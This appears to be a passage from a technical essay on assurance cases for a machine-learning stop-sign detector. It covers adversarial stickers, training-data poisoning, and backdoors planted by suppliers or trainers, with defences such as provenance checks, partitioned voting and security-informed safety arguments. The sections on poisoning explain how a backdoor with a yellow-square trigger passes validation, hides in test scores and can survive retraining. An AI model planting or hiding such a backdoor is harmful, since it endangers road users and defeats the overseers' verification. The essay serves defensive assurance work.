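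Scale is the other main obstacle. Paterson and colleagues write that formal verification can't yet handle the networks used in many industrial applications, despite continuing progress. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scale, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the relevant range of attacks. The paper covers models that handle both images and text, but the problems it identifies with smoothing (small radii and heavy computation) apply equally to the detector.

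### Writing the premise into the safety case

The developer can repair the argument without waiting for a better defence. In the 2021 guidance, the strategy for verification carries a hollow diamond, and Hawkins and colleagues explain that this lets a developer add approaches beyond testing and proof. An evaluation by people trying to defeat the detector would fit there:

- Goal: "Release {number} of the detector satisfies MLR3 against every attacker in threat model {version}."
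  - Context: the threat model.
  - Strategy: argue over a deliberate search for failures.
    - Goal: "The search found no arrangement of stickers that violates MLR3." Solution: the record of attack effort.
    - Goal: "The search was at least as thorough as an informed attacker's would be." Solution: a review of that record by outside specialists.
    - Goal: "No arrangement that the search missed violates MLR3." Undeveloped.
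    - Goal: "The developer reopens this argument whenever a listed condition occurs." Solution: the monitoring plan.

The undeveloped goal contains the premise that the original argument left out. If the developer wrote it as an assumption, a reader might think it was routine. Until the goal has support, the developer can claim only that a search of a stated size found nothing. The engineers responsible for the whole car need to know this because they can add protection that doesn't depend on the detector.

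The threat model for MLR3 should assume that the attacker has a copy of the detector. This assumption is cautious, but without it the developer would need evidence that the software will stay secret for as long as the cars are in use. The threat model should also list what it leaves out, such as posters and fake signs, with references to where the safety case covers them.

AMLAS already requires a verification log that explains which tests the team ran, why, and with what limits. The record of attack effort can extend it. The entries below are invented:

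| What to record | Example for the detector | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Full copy of the model and the tracking software | Results against an outsider don't carry over to an insider |
| People | Two teams that had no part in training the model | Developers may overlook weaknesses in their own design |
| Effort | 60 working days, 400,000 simulated placements, 150 printed stickers | Jain and colleagues' success rates rose sharply with more rounds |
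| Adaptation | How each team took the defences into account, and which combinations of methods it tried | Testing changes one at a time can miss a weakness |
| Results | Every failure and near miss, by sign and by distance | Averages hide the worst sign |
| Materials | Code, images and model version | Reviewers need to be able to repeat the search |

The last row is less trivial than it looks, because published code often doesn't run. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers on defences that linked to code, but could run the code for only 46 of them. Most of the rest still didn't work after a few hours' effort. The row on effort should count printed stickers separately from simulated ones because some defences do well on digital images but worse when the sticker is in front of a camera. Zheng and colleagues found this with PAD, which tended to misclassify people as patches.

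Pooling several attackers is also worthwhile. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model alone, although they used three times the budget. A record that lists only the total number of attempts would not show how varied those attempts were.

The conditions for reopening the argument can go into the deployment assumptions log, which G6.4 already obliges the developer to act on. For the detector, they might be:

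- someone publishes an attack that works on a similar detector, or a search method clearly better than those in the record;
- the team changes the model, the camera or the tracking software;
- an attacker turns out to have access or materials that the threat model excludes;
- a car misses a stop sign that someone has defaced;
- two years pass without a new search.

A named person needs to watch for each condition, and the manufacturer needs to decide in advance how the cars will operate while testers investigate it. If a working sticker design appears online, the manufacturer might have every car slow down at mapped junctions until the testers have tried it.

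## The premise that the training data has not been tampered with

Testers can miss a weakness that somebody planted during training, no matter how long they search for sticker designs that fool the detector. An attacker with a backdoor doesn't need to search, because the detector has already learned to give the wrong answer in response to a trigger the attacker chose. The detector's safety therefore depends partly on the history of its training data, which AMLAS's third stage covers.

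The developer supports G3.3, the claim that the data meets its requirements, with separate arguments for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and cites validation results for each.

Suppose a contractor who labels images slips 250 poisoned pictures into a set of 100,000. Each shows a stop sign with a small yellow square on it, and the contractor has left out the box that should surround the sign. A detector trained on this set might learn to ignore any stop sign with a yellow square. The set could still pass validation on all four counts:

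| Goal | Requirement for the detector | Evidence in the AMLAS example | Why the poisoned set passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| G3.4, relevance | Images resemble those from the car's camera and show UK signs | Comparison of cameras; removal of signs that don't apply in the UK | The poisoned pictures are photographs of UK stop signs |
| G3.5, completeness | Every viable combination of conditions appears | Counts for each condition | Extra pictures don't remove any combination |
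| G3.6, accuracy | Every box contains the whole sign | Staff training; a random check of boxes | A missing box breaks no rule about what boxes contain |
| G3.7, balance | Equal numbers of each sign | Counts for each sign | 250 pictures barely change the counts |

The accuracy requirement comes closest to catching the attack. If a more careful developer required a box around every visible stop sign, the poisoned pictures would violate that requirement. Even this wording fails against a clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters pictures but leaves every label correct, so the poisoned set can meet all four requirements in full. Vassilev and colleagues write that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker, one with no control over the labels.

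J3.1 (J2.2 in the 2025 diagram) is the free-text rationale for using these four types of requirement, and it is the natural place for a reviewer to ask why integrity isn't among them. G3.2 is less suitable because, although it claims that the data requirements are sufficient, they only have to make it *possible* to develop a model that meets its safety requirements. That may be true of a poisoned set, since some model trained on it might ignore 250 poisoned pictures. Paterson and colleagues took the four types from their own survey of the literature. A developer could fill in J3.1 by citing that survey, and that would satisfy many reviewers.

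To support a claim of integrity, the developer would have to show that the images came from authentic sources and that nobody altered them or their labels. The developer would also need reasons to believe that validation would have revealed any tampering, and that the attacker had no influence over the verification data.

### Where the images came from

Paterson and colleagues explain why pictures from Germany and from a different camera suit a car on British roads, but they don't discuss who supplied the pictures or had access to them. Similarly, Hawkins and colleagues want a team that reuses a dataset to explain in the data generation log how the data transfers to the new setting. The log could also record sources, but its purpose is to explain the team's own decisions rather than anything a dishonest supplier did.

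Large public datasets are a particular worry. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that an attacker could poison a substantial fraction of real datasets at reasonable cost. One reason is that some datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the publisher lists it and before a developer downloads it. A carmaker that sends its own camera cars round Britain avoids this problem unless it uses pictures from the web to fill gaps, such as a shortage of damaged signs in heavy rain.

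There is little sign so far that attackers poison the training data of systems like the detector. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, and the incidents they list involved a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service. All three kept learning from material that outsiders submitted after release. AMLAS mainly covers models whose training ends before use, so the detector isn't exposed in the same way unless the manufacturer retrains it on pictures from customers' cars. This is somewhat reassuring, but a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet would not appear in any list of incidents.

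Someone who only wants to cause a crash at one junction also has easier options, such as stealing the sign. Poisoning would appeal more to an attacker who wants a trigger that works on every car with the same software. The threat model should include an assessment of whether such an attacker is plausible, because that determines how much evidence is needed for the rest of the argument.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

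The most extensive evidence on how much poisoned data an attack needs comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

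The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on whether the attack worked.

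An attacker may be able to reach far more data than that. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of one common training set. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter models.

The study covered simple backdoors and no image detectors, so its figure of 250 is only illustrative for stop signs. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that a commercial model goes through, and they found that more training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. In its own account of the work, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

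Even so, the result undercuts a warrant many developers would find natural, which is that a large clean dataset will dilute whatever an attacker adds. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, collecting another million clean images may not help. Anthropic also points out that attackers are limited mainly by their access to training data rather than by how many examples they can insert. A developer who wants evidence of integrity should therefore check who can add or change images before looking at the size of the dataset.

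### Why the test scores look normal

AMLAS's tests do provide protection against some poisoning. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attacks that make a model worse at everything usually show up in ordinary performance measures. A backdoor affects very few inputs. Let $\pi$ be the share of test images that contain the trigger, $e_1$ the detector's error rate on those images, and $e_0$ its error rate on the rest. The error rate for the whole test is

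$$e_{\text{test}}=(1-\pi)\,e_0+\pi\,e_1$$

If the backdoor leaves $e_0$ unchanged, it can raise the total error rate by at most $\pi$. For example, if one test image in 10,000 shows a stop sign with a yellow square, the rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points, even if the detector misses every such sign. If no test image shows one, the rate doesn't change.

Experiments suggest that $e_0$ can stay about the same. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, Souly and colleagues' models still behaved normally when the trigger was absent, even if the prompt contained a similar phrase. The models' scores on standard benchmarks were close to those of models fine-tuned on clean data.

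Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan classifier. The bank can easily measure accuracy on held-out applications, but random spot checks will miss wrong behaviour on rare inputs. AMLAS adds harder cases to the random ones, but these cover conditions that naturally make detection difficult, such as fog and low light, and do not include a small yellow square on a clear day.

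The attacker may also have supplied the verification data. AMLAS requires the team to hide this data from the developers, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest more independence for more critical models, such as separate teams or data from different hospitals. Using separate teams doesn't help if both buy labels from the same contractor.

Suppose the developer sets aside a random fifth of the 100,000 images for verification. It will contain about 50 of the 250 poisoned images, each missing the box around the sign. A clean detector that finds those 50 signs will be marked down for 50 false alarms, because no sign is labelled there. A backdoored detector that ignores them will be marked correct, so the test would favour the backdoored model.

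Verification images from an unconnected source would avoid this, but they probably wouldn't contain the trigger, so the backdoor would stay hidden. A more informative test uses images from the original supplier with labels from somebody else. The backdoored detector would miss about 50 signs that the new labels mark, and anyone who looked at the failures would see a yellow square in each. This method would not expose a clean-label attack, because the old and new labels would match.

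### What an expert finds in a sample

Hawkins and colleagues suggest validating the data's accuracy by analysing how people collected and labelled it, using diverse sources, and asking experts to check subsets. In one of their examples, a clinician reviews a random sample of artificially altered medical scans to check that they remain credible.

The chance that a random check includes a poisoned image is calculated the same way as for NCSC's random audit of labels. If 250 of 100,000 images are poisoned, a check of 100 has about a 22% chance of including at least one, and a check of 1,000 has about a 92% chance. If the same 250 are in a set of a million, the chance for a check of 1,000 falls to about 22%. A team that collects more data to make the detector safer therefore also has to check more images to keep the same chance of including a poisoned one.

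The expert still has to recognise the poisoned image. If the expert recognises only one in ten, the chance of success with 1,000 images from the original set is again about 22%, because only 25 of the 250 poisoned images are recognisable. Checking whether an image is credible is the wrong test, because a photograph of a stop sign with a small yellow square on it is credible.

A reviewer who notices the missing box may still draw the wrong conclusion. A check of 1,000 images contains 2.5 poisoned ones on average. If honest labellers make mistakes in 2% of images, the check also finds about 20 ordinary errors. The reviewer would probably correct all of them and report an acceptable error rate. It would help if AMLAS told reviewers to compare the faulty images and look for something they share.

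The same expert could do more with a targeted check. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that compare the outputs of several models trained on different parts of the data. The developer could train a second detector on pictures from other suppliers, run it on all 100,000 images, and ask the expert to review only those where it finds a stop sign missing from the labels. This would probably find many of the contractor's 250 pictures without relying on chance, but it also depends on at least one supplier being honest.

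### Backdoors planted by whoever trained the model

The detector starts from the weights of an autonomous truck's model, so its developer depends on the truck company's training process as well as its data, which gives an attacker more opportunities to tamper. Goldwasser and colleagues studied dishonest trainers and proved two results.

One result is that the trainer of any classifier can add a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use. The backdoor is built with a digital signature scheme, the kind of cryptography that authenticates software updates. Someone who can run the original and backdoored models, but can't look inside them, has no feasible way to find even one input on which they differ. Such a backdoor can also survive further training.

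The other result covers customers who can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. For certain simple kinds of network, the trainer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored network from a clean one.

The first result assumes that the signature scheme is secure. The second assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, namely lattice problems for one kind of network and, for the other, the planted clique problem, which involves finding a hidden, fully connected group of nodes in a random graph. Most cryptographers would accept these assumptions, but the networks in the second result are much simpler than an object detector. For a detector whose weights the developer can inspect, Goldwasser and colleagues prove neither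 that backdoors can stay hidden nor that inspection can find them.

Their results also affect the argument about evasion. The trainer could produce a classifier that nobody can distinguish from a robust one, although every input has a slightly altered version that fools it. Testers who could only run the model would fail to find these altered inputs, and their record of attack effort would look like strong evidence of robustness.

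An attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. Goldwasser and colleagues thought it likely that such backdoors would be detectable, judging by existing defences. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit for attackers who influence training only through labels. Let $V(x)=1$ if input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the attacker's set of labelled examples. Training on $S$ gives a model, and $B$ reports whether the backdoor fires on an input:

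$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),\,x)$$

If the attack works, $h_S(x)$ equals $V(x)$ for nearly all inputs, so the training process has learned the trigger rule from the examples in $S$. A defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples of their own can run the same process and learn the rule too. So an attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models agreed with the theorem.

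Kaneko's theorem concerns reconstructing a backdoor's trigger, not discovering that a backdoor exists. Before release, the developer has no examples with known triggers to learn from. The theorem becomes useful after an accident investigation has turned up a few hundred defaced signs, because it implies that the developer can work out the rule and block it. But the developer can't rely on the theorem if the backdoor came with the truck's weights, since the truck company may have had other ways to install it.

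### Records, signatures and quality standards

A supplier can compute a cryptographic hash of every image and label file and sign the list of hashes. The developer can then show that the training run used exactly those files. This is strong evidence against tampering in transit or in storage, and it would expose a web image that had changed since the publisher listed it.

A signature provides no evidence about what happened to the data before it was signed. If the dishonest contractor finishes labelling on Monday and the supplier signs the files on Tuesday, the signature protects the poisoned version. Vassilev and colleagues suggest measures for provenance (the record of where data came from) and integrity after someone has cleaned a dataset, so the signature's value depends on how well the data was cleaned.

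Written records could cover more of the training data's history. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) found that model cards and datasheets, the best-known formats for describing models and datasets, have no section on security. Appel proposes adding questions to datasheets, including whether anyone took measures against attacks and whether there is a list of successful attacks or malicious access. A developer could cite the answers in a safety case, but an empty list might only mean that nobody looked for attacks. Boenisch and colleagues, whom Appel cites, found that 24% of the practitioners they interviewed had not heard of any attack on a list that included poisoning.

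Data-quality standards such as the ISO/IEC 5259 series can make the evidence for AMLAS's four existing goals more consistent between suppliers. Ordinary quality measures won't establish integrity, because a poisoned dataset can score well on them for the same reasons that it passes AMLAS validation. A certificate would mainly be evidence about the supplier's process. It would support a claim that the data has not been tampered with only if that process included controls on who can change the data, and the developer would have to state that as a warrant.

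### Looking for the backdoor

Vassilev and colleagues describe weaknesses in each of the main kinds of tools for finding backdoors. Tools that look for unusual training examples work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, but the contractor controls only 0.25%. One early method removes any example that lowers the model's accuracy. It would probably keep the contractor's pictures, because a good backdoor doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary images.

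Other tools try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model, usually on the assumption that it is a fixed pattern. Researchers have also trained programs to classify whole models as clean or backdoored, but this requires thousands of example models. Most of this work concerns image classifiers and fixed triggers, so it is more relevant to a stop-sign detector than to many other systems. However, an attacker who had read it would choose a different kind of trigger.

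Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. A yellow square that predicts "no stop sign" is statistically the same kind of thing as a red octagon that predicts "stop sign". A detection tool must therefore assume something about how backdoors differ from natural features, and the safety case should state that assumption next to the tool's report.

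Someone who poisons data has to commit to the poisoned examples before the developer inspects them, whereas an attacker who uses stickers can study the finished detector first. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. The defender's advantage lasts only if the developer keeps the training data and inspects it again as better tools appear.

### Voting among separately trained models

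Certified defences offer a proof that doesn't depend on recognising poisoned images. Vassilev and colleagues name Deep Partition Aggregation as one example. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote. The splitting rule must assign each image independently of the others, because otherwise one added image could change the assignment of all the rest. An added image then goes into only one part and can change at most one vote.

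Suppose the leading answer has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up has $n_B$. Each changed vote takes one from the leader and may give one to the runner-up. After $t$ changes, the leader is certain to stay ahead if

$$n_A-t>n_B+t,\quad\text{that is,}\quad t<\frac{n_A-n_B}{2}$$

If 50 models vote 40 to 10 that a frame shows a stop sign, no set of 14 poisoned images can change the answer. With 15, the vote could become 25 to 25, and the outcome would depend on the rule for ties.

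The leading answer would need a margin of more than 500 votes to withstand the contractor's 250 images. The developer would therefore need at least 501 models, even if they always agreed, and each would learn from only about 200 of the 100,000 images. Few people would trust a stop-sign detector trained on 200 images, and the car would have to run all 501 models on every frame.

The proof rests on the conservative assumption that one poisoned image is enough to control a model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, even 100 poisoned documents were too few, so a vote among 50 models might resist far more than 14 poisoned images in practice. The developer can present this as a reasonable expectation, but not as part of the proof.

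The method fits the threat of a dishonest supplier better if the developer splits the data by supplier. With five models, each trained on one supplier's data, a unanimous result would still win by at least three votes to two if two suppliers were dishonest, however many images they altered. Each model would have about 20,000 images if the suppliers contributed equally. The suppliers must not share a labelling contractor, and the developer would have to adapt the voting, since a detector outputs boxes as well as labels.

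Starting from the truck's weights would defeat either version, because all the models would inherit them and a single backdoor could change every vote at once. Even with clean weights, the answer for that frame may still be wrong for ordinary reasons, since the certificate shows only that a limited amount of poisoning would not have changed it.

### A data-integrity branch

A developer could add integrity to the AMLAS structure as a new goal with its own support:

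- Goal G3.8: "Nobody has tampered with the data or starting weights of release {number} so as to change how the detector treats stop signs."
  - Context: the threat model, which covers suppliers, labellers and everyone with access to stored files.
  - Context: the manifest, a signed list of all images, labels and weights with their sources.
  - Strategy: argue over each point at which an attacker could interfere.
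    - Goal: "The training run used only files that match the manifest." Solution: the log of signature checks.
    - Goal: "No labeller falsified the labels of stop signs." Solution: a comparison with labels from an unconnected firm.
    - Goal: "No supplier altered the images themselves." Undeveloped.
    - Goal: "The checks on the data find at least {percentage} of poisoned images." Solution: results of a trial with planted images.
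    - Goal: "Nobody who could alter the development data could also alter the verification data." Solution: contracts and access records.
    - Goal: "The pretrained weights contain no backdoor that affects stop signs." Undeveloped.
    - Goal: "The developer can trace poisoned data and replace the model if tampering comes to light." Solution: archived data and a rehearsed plan for retraining.

The trial with planted images measures how well expert reviewers spot tampering, which would otherwise be a guess. The developer marks some images in a copy of the dataset, doesn't tell the reviewers which ones, and counts how many they find. If they recognise half of the planted images, the 92% chance for a check of 1,000 images falls to about 71%. The trial gives little evidence about marks unlike the planted ones, so someone outside the review team should choose a varied set of marks.

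Tracing tampered data matters because prevention may fail. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, a technique that traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples that caused it. This is possible only if the developer has kept those examples and knows who supplied each one.

G3.8 should directly support G2.2, the claim that the model meets its safety requirements, so that anyone reading the main argument can see G3.8's undeveloped parts. AMLAS instead connects its data argument to G2.2 through an assurance claim point. This is reasonable for ordinary data faults, because the verification tests give the developer another chance to catch them, but those tests are very unlikely to catch a backdoor.

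The goal about pretrained weights will probably be the hardest to support. Vassilev and colleagues call robustness to poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem. Retraining the truck's network on British road signs isn't enough, because some attackers have designed backdoors to survive retraining of the last few layers on clean data. The truck company could hand over its data, code and random numbers so the developer could repeat the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, which would prevent the attack in their second result. The developer would still have to trust the truck company's data and code.

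The developer could also train the detector from scratch. This would mainly take more time and computing power, but it would remove the goal about pretrained weights from the safety case and leave the developer with one fewer company to trust.

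## Security-informed safety cases: what an attacker changes in a safety argument

The sticker requirement and the data-integrity branch each account for an attacker in one part of the detector's argument. Attackers can also undermine claims elsewhere in the car's safety case, including many unrelated to machine learning. A security-informed safety case still has a top claim about safety, but its claims, reasoning and evidence account for people who deliberately try to make the system unsafe.

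A security assurance case has a different top claim, that the system is acceptably secure. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) examines how developers can build such cases. A security case for the self-driving car would have to cover theft of the owner's travel history, which can't cause a collision. In *Security Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield distinguish safety, which protects the environment from the system, from security, which protects the system from its environment.

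A manufacturer could write a safety case and a security case and still not have a security-informed safety case. Suppose the safety team assumes that every car runs the software it tested, and the security team argues that nobody can read the owner's data. Both arguments may be sound, but neither rules out someone replacing the software.

### Reviewing an existing safety case

The idea goes back at least to 2013. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) argued that engineers could no longer assume a safety system was immune to attack because it used unusual hardware or had no network connection, since that isolation was often a myth.

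The method starts from an existing safety case. The reviewer writes it out in CAE, asks how an attack could affect each claim, then looks for security controls that could support the affected claims. Controls change the design, which can affect other claims, so the reviewer repeats the process.

They tried this on the outline of a safety case for a device such as an infusion pump:

| Original claim | What the review changes |
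|---|---|
| The deployed device delivers its service | The environment description gains a threat model, and a new claim says that the device doesn't help anyone attack it or other systems |
| It will go on doing so | The argument covers malicious events as well as component failures |
| Its configuration is right | The wording stays, but the argument below needs more detail, for example on who can change the settings |
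| The supplied device is equivalent to the one the evaluators examined | The wording stays, but the claim matters much more |
| The developer has addressed vulnerabilities and hazards | The argument extends from the product to the development process and the organisations involved |

Several claims keep their wording, so a reader who compared only the claims would miss much of the change. Likewise, G1.1 for the stop-sign detector could stay as it is, but the description of the operating environment it cites would have to include people who tamper with signs.

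Bloomfield and colleagues also add a claim about confidentiality, partly because leaked design details can help an attacker. Someone with a stolen copy of the detector's weights can search for a sticker that fools it, even though the theft itself causes no accident. This goes further than AMLAS's rule on security requirements, under which confidentiality alone would probably not qualify.

The new claims are matched with supporting entries in a US government catalogue of security controls. For the claim about configuration, these include separating duties and giving each user as few privileges as possible. Evidence that a control exists shows only conformance, so the developer still needs a warrant that the control would stop the attackers in the threat model.

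The 2013 paper concludes that a significant portion of a security-informed safety case must address security explicitly. This conclusion is based on a simplified example, but a real case would probably need at least as much explicit treatment of security.

### Failure rates and independence

According to the same paper, the hazards stay the same when an attacker enters the argument, but engineers may have to revise how likely each hazard is to lead to an accident. A fault tree shows why. It traces an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and a minimal cut set is a combination with no unnecessary members. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, give an example with three such sets: fault A alone, B together with C, and E together with F. If the faults are rare and independent, the probability of the accident is roughly

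$$P\approx p_A+p_Bp_C+p_Ep_F$$

Suppose each fault has a probability of 0.001 per year. A contributes 0.001 and each pair contributes only a millionth, so a safety engineer would reasonably spend the budget on A. But if someone can cause B and C together, the product $p_Bp_C$ is irrelevant. The risk from that pair then depends on how likely anyone is to carry out the attack, and there may be no data on this.

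Nigam and colleagues say that quantitative safety arguments based on fault probabilities no longer make sense once security is considered. The cut sets are still useful because they list combinations of faults that a security tester can try to cause, but engineers shouldn't use the fault rates to decide which combinations an attacker would choose.

Independence also explains the benefit of voting. For the pedestrian detector from Hawkins and colleagues, which is right in 80% of frames, the five-frame majority reaches 94% only because the calculation treats the frames as independent:

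$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k}=0.205+0.410+0.328\approx0.94$$

Now suppose the errors depend entirely on the pedestrian, so that the detector finds 80% of pedestrians in every frame and misses the rest in every frame. A majority vote is then right 80% of the time, the same as a single frame, so voting doesn't help.

Real detectors probably fall in between. If this one misses 10% of pedestrians in every frame, and makes enough independent errors on the others to bring its overall score to 80%, the five-frame majority is right about 89% of the time. Using more frames could never raise this above 90%.

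Frames can fail together even without an attacker. If a jacket's pattern fools the detector in every frame, extra frames don't help. With 15 frames, the figure for independent errors would rise to 99.6%, but the detector would still miss the wearer. A safety case that cites the 94% figure therefore needs a claim about what makes frames fail together, including deliberate causes.

Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and their usual remedy is diversity, which means using channels that work in different ways. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) reviewed the evidence for diversity in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, part of the TIGARS project. They report that adding a second, independently written program typically makes failure 10 to 100 times less likely. If each program failed once in 10,000 uses and the failures were independent,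 both would fail together once in 100 million uses. The experiments suggest a joint failure rate between one in 100,000 and one in a million. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so separate developers make similar mistakes.

Those experiments concerned accidental faults. Diversity can also help against attackers, because a printed pattern that fools a camera won't necessarily fool a LiDAR, which measures distance with a laser. But the argument should rest on how hard it is for one attacker to defeat both sensors at once, which multiplying their failure rates wouldn't show. Each extra channel also gives the attacker something else to attack, and TIGARS advises weighing that against the benefit.

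### Safety mechanisms as targets

Nigam and colleagues describe an airbag that inflates only if a crash sensor and a gyroscope both indicate a crash. A component called a voter compares the signals to prevent the airbag from going off by accident. An attacker who wants to set off the airbag has to fake both signals or tamper with the voter. Preventing it from inflating in a real crash is easier, because blocking either signal is enough.

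If a voter needs $M$ of $N$ signals to act, an attacker can trigger it by faking $M$ of them or disable it by blocking $N-M+1$. Raising $M$ makes the first attack harder and the second easier. A safety case that treats the voter purely as protection will cover only one of these attacks.

Stopping when something goes wrong has a similar drawback. Netkachova and Bloomfield found that many industrial systems are designed to do this, which makes them relatively easy for an attacker to take out of service. An attacker could stop a self-driving car in the middle of a junction if the car brakes whenever its camera seems unreliable. Anyone who claims that "the car enters a safe state" therefore has to specify where stopping is safe and what happens if someone can make the car stop repeatedly.

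### Suppliers, tools and the life of evidence

Safety standards already call for developers to justify their trust in software tools. With an attacker involved, Bloomfield and colleagues (2013) say, developers also have to consider a tool that has been made to insert malicious code or omit findings. For the detector, this could be a testing program that leaves every failure involving a yellow square out of its report. The team could read that report carefully and still suspect nothing. Running the same tests with an unrelated tool would help, unless both tools depend on the same compromised library.

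The same paper warns that defences weaken as attackers gain skill and better technology, which may shorten the working life of equipment. When a defence fails, the manufacturer has to change cars already on the road. Warg and Skoglund (2019), in *Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems*, note that remote updates may be necessary to close security holes, but the developer then has to show that updates don't compromise safety. The developer has to show this for well-meant updates as well as malicious ones.

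In a TIGARS experiment, researchers retrained a neural network that classified network traffic as clean or malicious. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test items that it had previously classified correctly, or less than half a percent. In a system with two channels, these new errors might fall where the other channel is weak. Higher average accuracy doesn't show that the pair is safer, so the developer has to test the two channels together again.

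### TIGARS and PAS 11281

TIGARS brought together Adelard, the engineering company Witz, City University and two Japanese universities. The York programme that produced AMLAS provided some of the funding. The project's main test vehicle was a modified Yamaha golf cart, intended as a taxi on private land. The cart used YOLO to detect objects, and a stereo camera and LiDAR to measure distances.

The researchers applied PAS 11281 to the cart. This is a British code of practice from 2018 on how security affects safety in connected vehicles and the systems around them. Adelard developed it, and the standards body BSI published it. Its recommendations cover six areas:

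- security policy, organisation and culture
- a development process that takes account of security
- keeping defences effective
- managing incidents
- secure and safe design
- contributing to a safe and secure world.

The last area reflects the number of companies that contribute to a car. If each improves the security of its own products, the whole supply chain benefits.

The code's guidance on risk assessment points out that security can change which systems affect safety, where the boundary of the system lies, who has a stake in it, and whether the designers' assumptions hold. A server that sends map updates might be outside the boundary in an ordinary safety analysis, but it belongs inside if an attacker could use it to delete junctions from the map.

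Bloomfield and colleagues describe a seven-step risk assessment and apply one step, the preliminary analysis, to the cart. They use a hazard and operability study (Hazop), in which a team examines each connection between components and uses guidewords to identify what could go wrong. The security-informed version adds malicious acts to the possible causes and security experts to the team.

One entry covers the case where no image arrives from the camera. The causes include a hardware failure and someone tampering with the lens, and the hazard is that the cart stops unnecessarily. The team recommended checking that the camera feed is live and that the image quality is good. These checks are simple and useful for either cause. They wouldn't help with a sticker on a stop sign, because the camera would still deliver a sharp picture of the sign. That attack belongs under a different guideword,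 for an output that arrives but is wrong.

The team assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the vehicle, because anyone can buy a car once it is on sale and practise on it. This supports giving the attacker in MLR3's threat model a copy of the detector. The team found credible threats to the ML components if an attacker could modify their inputs or outputs. The conventional parts were also vulnerable, since false data sent to the component that sets the target speed could make the cart hit an obstacle that its LiDAR had detected.

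The exercise was a limited test of PAS 11281 because Adelard had written the code it was assessing, and the cart was a research vehicle whose developers had done only preliminary work on security. The researchers expect the code to be challenging for industry, but say that a more mature vehicle might have given different results. They suggest applying part of the code where a project lacks the necessary processes or information. They also describe security-informed safety cases as "still novel" and call for more training, since many decisions depend on expert judgement.

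### Ways to join safety and security

Warg and Skoglund credit Taguchi and colleagues with patterns for combining safety and security, keeping them entirely separate, and handling the dependencies between them in various ways. If they are kept separate, neither argument covers the replaced software. The practical options are to merge the arguments, put security underneath safety, or write two arguments that refer to each other.

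Researchers at McMaster University in Canada first tried merging safety and security in one argument. In 2018 they published an assurance case for remote software updates in cars that treated the two as equals. It worked reasonably well and helped them find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a framework for secure updates. They later doubted the approach because malicious acts can bypass the protections that a safety analysis relies on.

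In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, Bandur, Lawford and colleagues start with a finished safety argument and check its claims and assumptions from the top down for ones an attacker could defeat. Their example is a takeaway coffee cup, chosen because it contains no software. The original argument assumes that the cup's material isn't toxic, and relies on instructions and a weekly check to protect stored cups from moisture, pressure and toxic substances. These measures wouldn't stop someone from deliberately poisoning the cups.

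Their first repair adds three claims to the three about safe storage: that the store restricts and monitors access, that the packages resist tampering, and that someone has vetted the people with access. The result is easy to follow, but it keeps the safety and security claims separate, which causes some duplication and makes it harder to notice how the two interact. They then rewrite all six claims as four. One is that the storage protects cups from harm "by accident or malicious action", and another is that at least two people carry out the weekly check and keep a record that nobody can alter.

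The rewriting usefully makes people think about both causes at once, but it is risky for ML components, where accidents and attacks need different evidence. Suppose a developer merged two of the detector's goals into "The detector finds partly covered signs, whether the covering is accidental or deliberate". Tests on randomly placed stickers would support the accidental half but provide very little evidence for the deliberate half. If the merged goal had a single solution beneath it, a reader could easily believe that the tests covered both. Developers should split a merged claim like this again before linking it to evidence.

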